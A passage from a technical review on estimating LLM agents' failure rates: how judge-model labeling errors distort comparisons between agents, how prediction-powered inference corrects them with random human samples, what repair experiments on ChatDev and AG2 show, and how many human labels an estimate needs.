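Suppose agent A skips a required check in 30% of its traces and agent B in 25%. Specificity is 0.97 for both.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 25% |
| Reported rate if sensitivity is 0.77 for both | 25.2% | 21.5% |
| Reported rate if sensitivity is 0.60 for A and 0.77 for B | 20.1% | 21.5% |

When the annotator has the same error rates on both agents, the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3.7 but keeps its direction. When the annotator misses more of A's failures, A wrongly looks like the more careful agent, by 1.4 points. Correcting both agents' failure rates with the same sensitivity of 0.77 widens this false gap to 1.9 points.

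Labeling error rates are likely to differ between agents when one agent writes longer traces. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three models that judged whether web agents had succeeded. The models recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Long runs also tend to involve harder tasks, so length may not be the cause, but the models would underrate an agent with long runs either way.

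Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how often labeling errors affect comparisons between two versions of a coding agent. Three models judged the code that each version wrote for 250 SWE-bench issues, and the project's own tests supplied the correct labels. In 32 of 60 comparisons, differences in the judges' errors between the two versions had a detectable effect. On customer-service tasks, one model's labels reversed a nine-point gap because the model penalized a procedural habit that did not affect the official result. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the SWE-bench comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5.

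Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a more extreme example from biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judging model's labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting for the judge's errors with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, which the shared error rates did not reflect, and the correction magnified this mismatch by dividing by a small number.

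All three studies concern judgments of success or correctness. Failure categories are probably at least as vulnerable, because annotators agree less on them.

Labeling errors are less likely to reverse large differences. If agent A's true rate were 45%, its reported rate would be 28.7% even with the lower sensitivity, so it would still look worse than the other agent, at 21.5%. The same reasoning supports the MAST finding that MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer specification and coordination failures than ChatDev. Missed failures alone could explain that difference only if o1 were at most 40% as sensitive on MetaGPT's traces as on ChatDev's. The finding that MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures is less secure, since a sensitivity of 0.77 on MetaGPT's traces and 0.49 on ChatDev's would produce it even if both had the same number.

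### Correcting rates with a random human sample

Researchers can avoid borrowing error rates from another agent by having people label a random sample of the traces they want to describe. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines such a sample with a model's labels for the whole set:

corrected rate = model's rate on all traces + (human rate on the sample − model's rate on the sample)

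Suppose a model marks a failure in 25% of 5,000 traces. People then label a random sample of 200 and mark a failure in 62 (31%), while the model marked 52 of the same 200 (26%). The model's rate is 5 points too low on the sample, so adding 5 points to its overall rate of 25% gives a corrected rate of 30%. This is below the 31% that people found because the model marked 26% of the sample but 25% of the full set, which suggests that failures were slightly more common in the sample.

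As long as the sample is random, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A common refinement gives the model's labels less weight when they track the human labels poorly. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, applying one set of error rates to four agents never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts and left errors of up to 24.5 points. A related method with random human checks kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points.

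Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method on 568 records of agents working with users. Experts labeled 52.5% of the records risky, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 65.5% risky. According to GLIDE's *Case Study*, the kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.57. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels and combined those 100 with Claude's labels. The resulting intervals covered the true rate as often as they should and were as narrow as intervals based on 143 to 157 expert labels alone. However, each record needed only one yes/no label, and a codebook with many categories would need a separate correction for each.

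Adding a model's judgments to human labels can help less when comparing two versions of an agent. Li found that with 80 human-labeled tasks, adding them narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only 5%. Two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the model to detect.

Estimating the rate of a rare failure still takes a lot of human checking. In the earlier example, the model marked about 45 of 1,000 traces for a failure that occurred in 20. People could check all 45 and find the 15 real cases. The other five would be among the 955 unmarked traces, and a random sample of 100 of those would usually contain one or none. Finding none would give an estimate of 1.5%, and finding one would give about 2.5%.

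Prediction-powered inference also treats the human labels as correct. The adjudicator for *Repair or Resample?* found repeated or stalled progress far more often than the original annotators had, and the method would move a model's rate toward whichever set of labels the researchers supplied. Merad and colleagues list disagreement among experts as an unsolved problem for the method.

Accurate labels can't make up for an unrepresentative collection of traces. The GitHub episodes in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* come from 467 problem reports and proposed code changes that people chose to post. The paper warns against reading its frequencies as rates for agents in general.

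### Fixing an agent and counting its failures again

Developers can also test a diagnosis by acting on it. In ChatDev's traces, Cemri and colleagues saw the chief product officer agent end discussions before the agents had dealt with all the requirements. They rewrote the role instructions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the tester to look for unusual cases. In a separate version, they changed the workflow by adding a verification step that sends the program back for more work until the chief technology officer agent confirms that it satisfies every review.

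They made similar changes to a group of AG2 agents that solves math problems. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| | Original | New instructions | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4 | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

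ChatDev's gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points on the programming tasks amount to three and five more programs. Even if the new workflow lost none of the eight tasks that the original solved, a result that one-sided would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The AG2 results are more reliable because they average six repetitions on 200 problems. With GPT-4o, both changes to AG2 produced statistically significant improvements.

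o1 then labeled traces from before and after the changes. It marked fewer failures of various kinds afterward, and Cemri and colleagues conclude that the new workflow was more effective than the new instructions for both systems. The success rates support that for ChatDev but not for AG2, where the new workflow did no better than the new instructions with either model. A system can have fewer marked failures without solving more tasks, so the labels aren't necessarily wrong, but they were a poor guide to which repair worked better.

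Using o1 to label both sets cancels errors that it makes at the same rate on each, although these errors still shrink the measured difference. Errors that vary with the traces don't cancel, and the new workflow changed the traces considerably by adding rounds of review. o1 may miss more in the longer traces, or it may label the added reviews as adequate verification when they are still superficial.

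The success rates don't depend on o1's labels, so they are better evidence that the team had found something worth fixing. But another round of review might help almost any system, whatever its most common failure. In a more demanding test, researchers would first predict which categories a repair should reduce and which it should leave unchanged. People would then label a random sample of old and new traces without knowing which version produced each one.

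### Counting errors without naming their type

Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by counting errors by location and assigning types later. Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) describes an experiment on about 50 failed traces, or 700 spans, from Tau-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.865 when experts marked where the errors were, but 0.094 when they chose a type from a fixed list. It was 0.759 when they wrote free-text criticisms that were sorted into types afterward.

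Atla sells evaluation tools built around free-text criticisms, so the result favors its product. The article doesn't describe the list of types, which may have been unusually hard to apply. Agreement on type was 0.094, far below the 0.41 that Qi and colleagues found for categories on similar tasks. If one model sorted all the criticisms, it would also have applied the boundaries between types more consistently than several people would. Still, the gap between agreement on location and agreement on type is very large, and it is consistent with the results from Qi and colleagues. A count of faulty steps is probably more reliable than a breakdown of those steps by cause.

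Atla's own model annotator shows the same gap. Experts accepted 88.5% of the locations it flagged but only 64.3% of its explanations. Atla tuned it to flag too much because people can discard false alarms later. That is sensible for finding errors to inspect, but counting the raw flags would overstate how often agents go wrong.

### How many human labels a rate needs

With human labels alone, the number of randomly chosen traces needed for a 95% interval is

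labels = 1.96² × true rate × (1 − true rate) / margin²

Estimating the rate of a failure that occurs in 30% of traces to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323 human-labeled traces. If a model has already labeled a very large set, prediction-powered inference multiplies this number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the human and model labels. For a model with a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.97, the correlation would be 0.78 at this failure rate, reducing the number to about 126 traces. At half an hour per trace, the labeling would take one person about 63 hours instead of 161. Estimating the difference between two agents with the same margin and method would take about 250 human-labeled traces from each, assuming similar rates and separate random samples.
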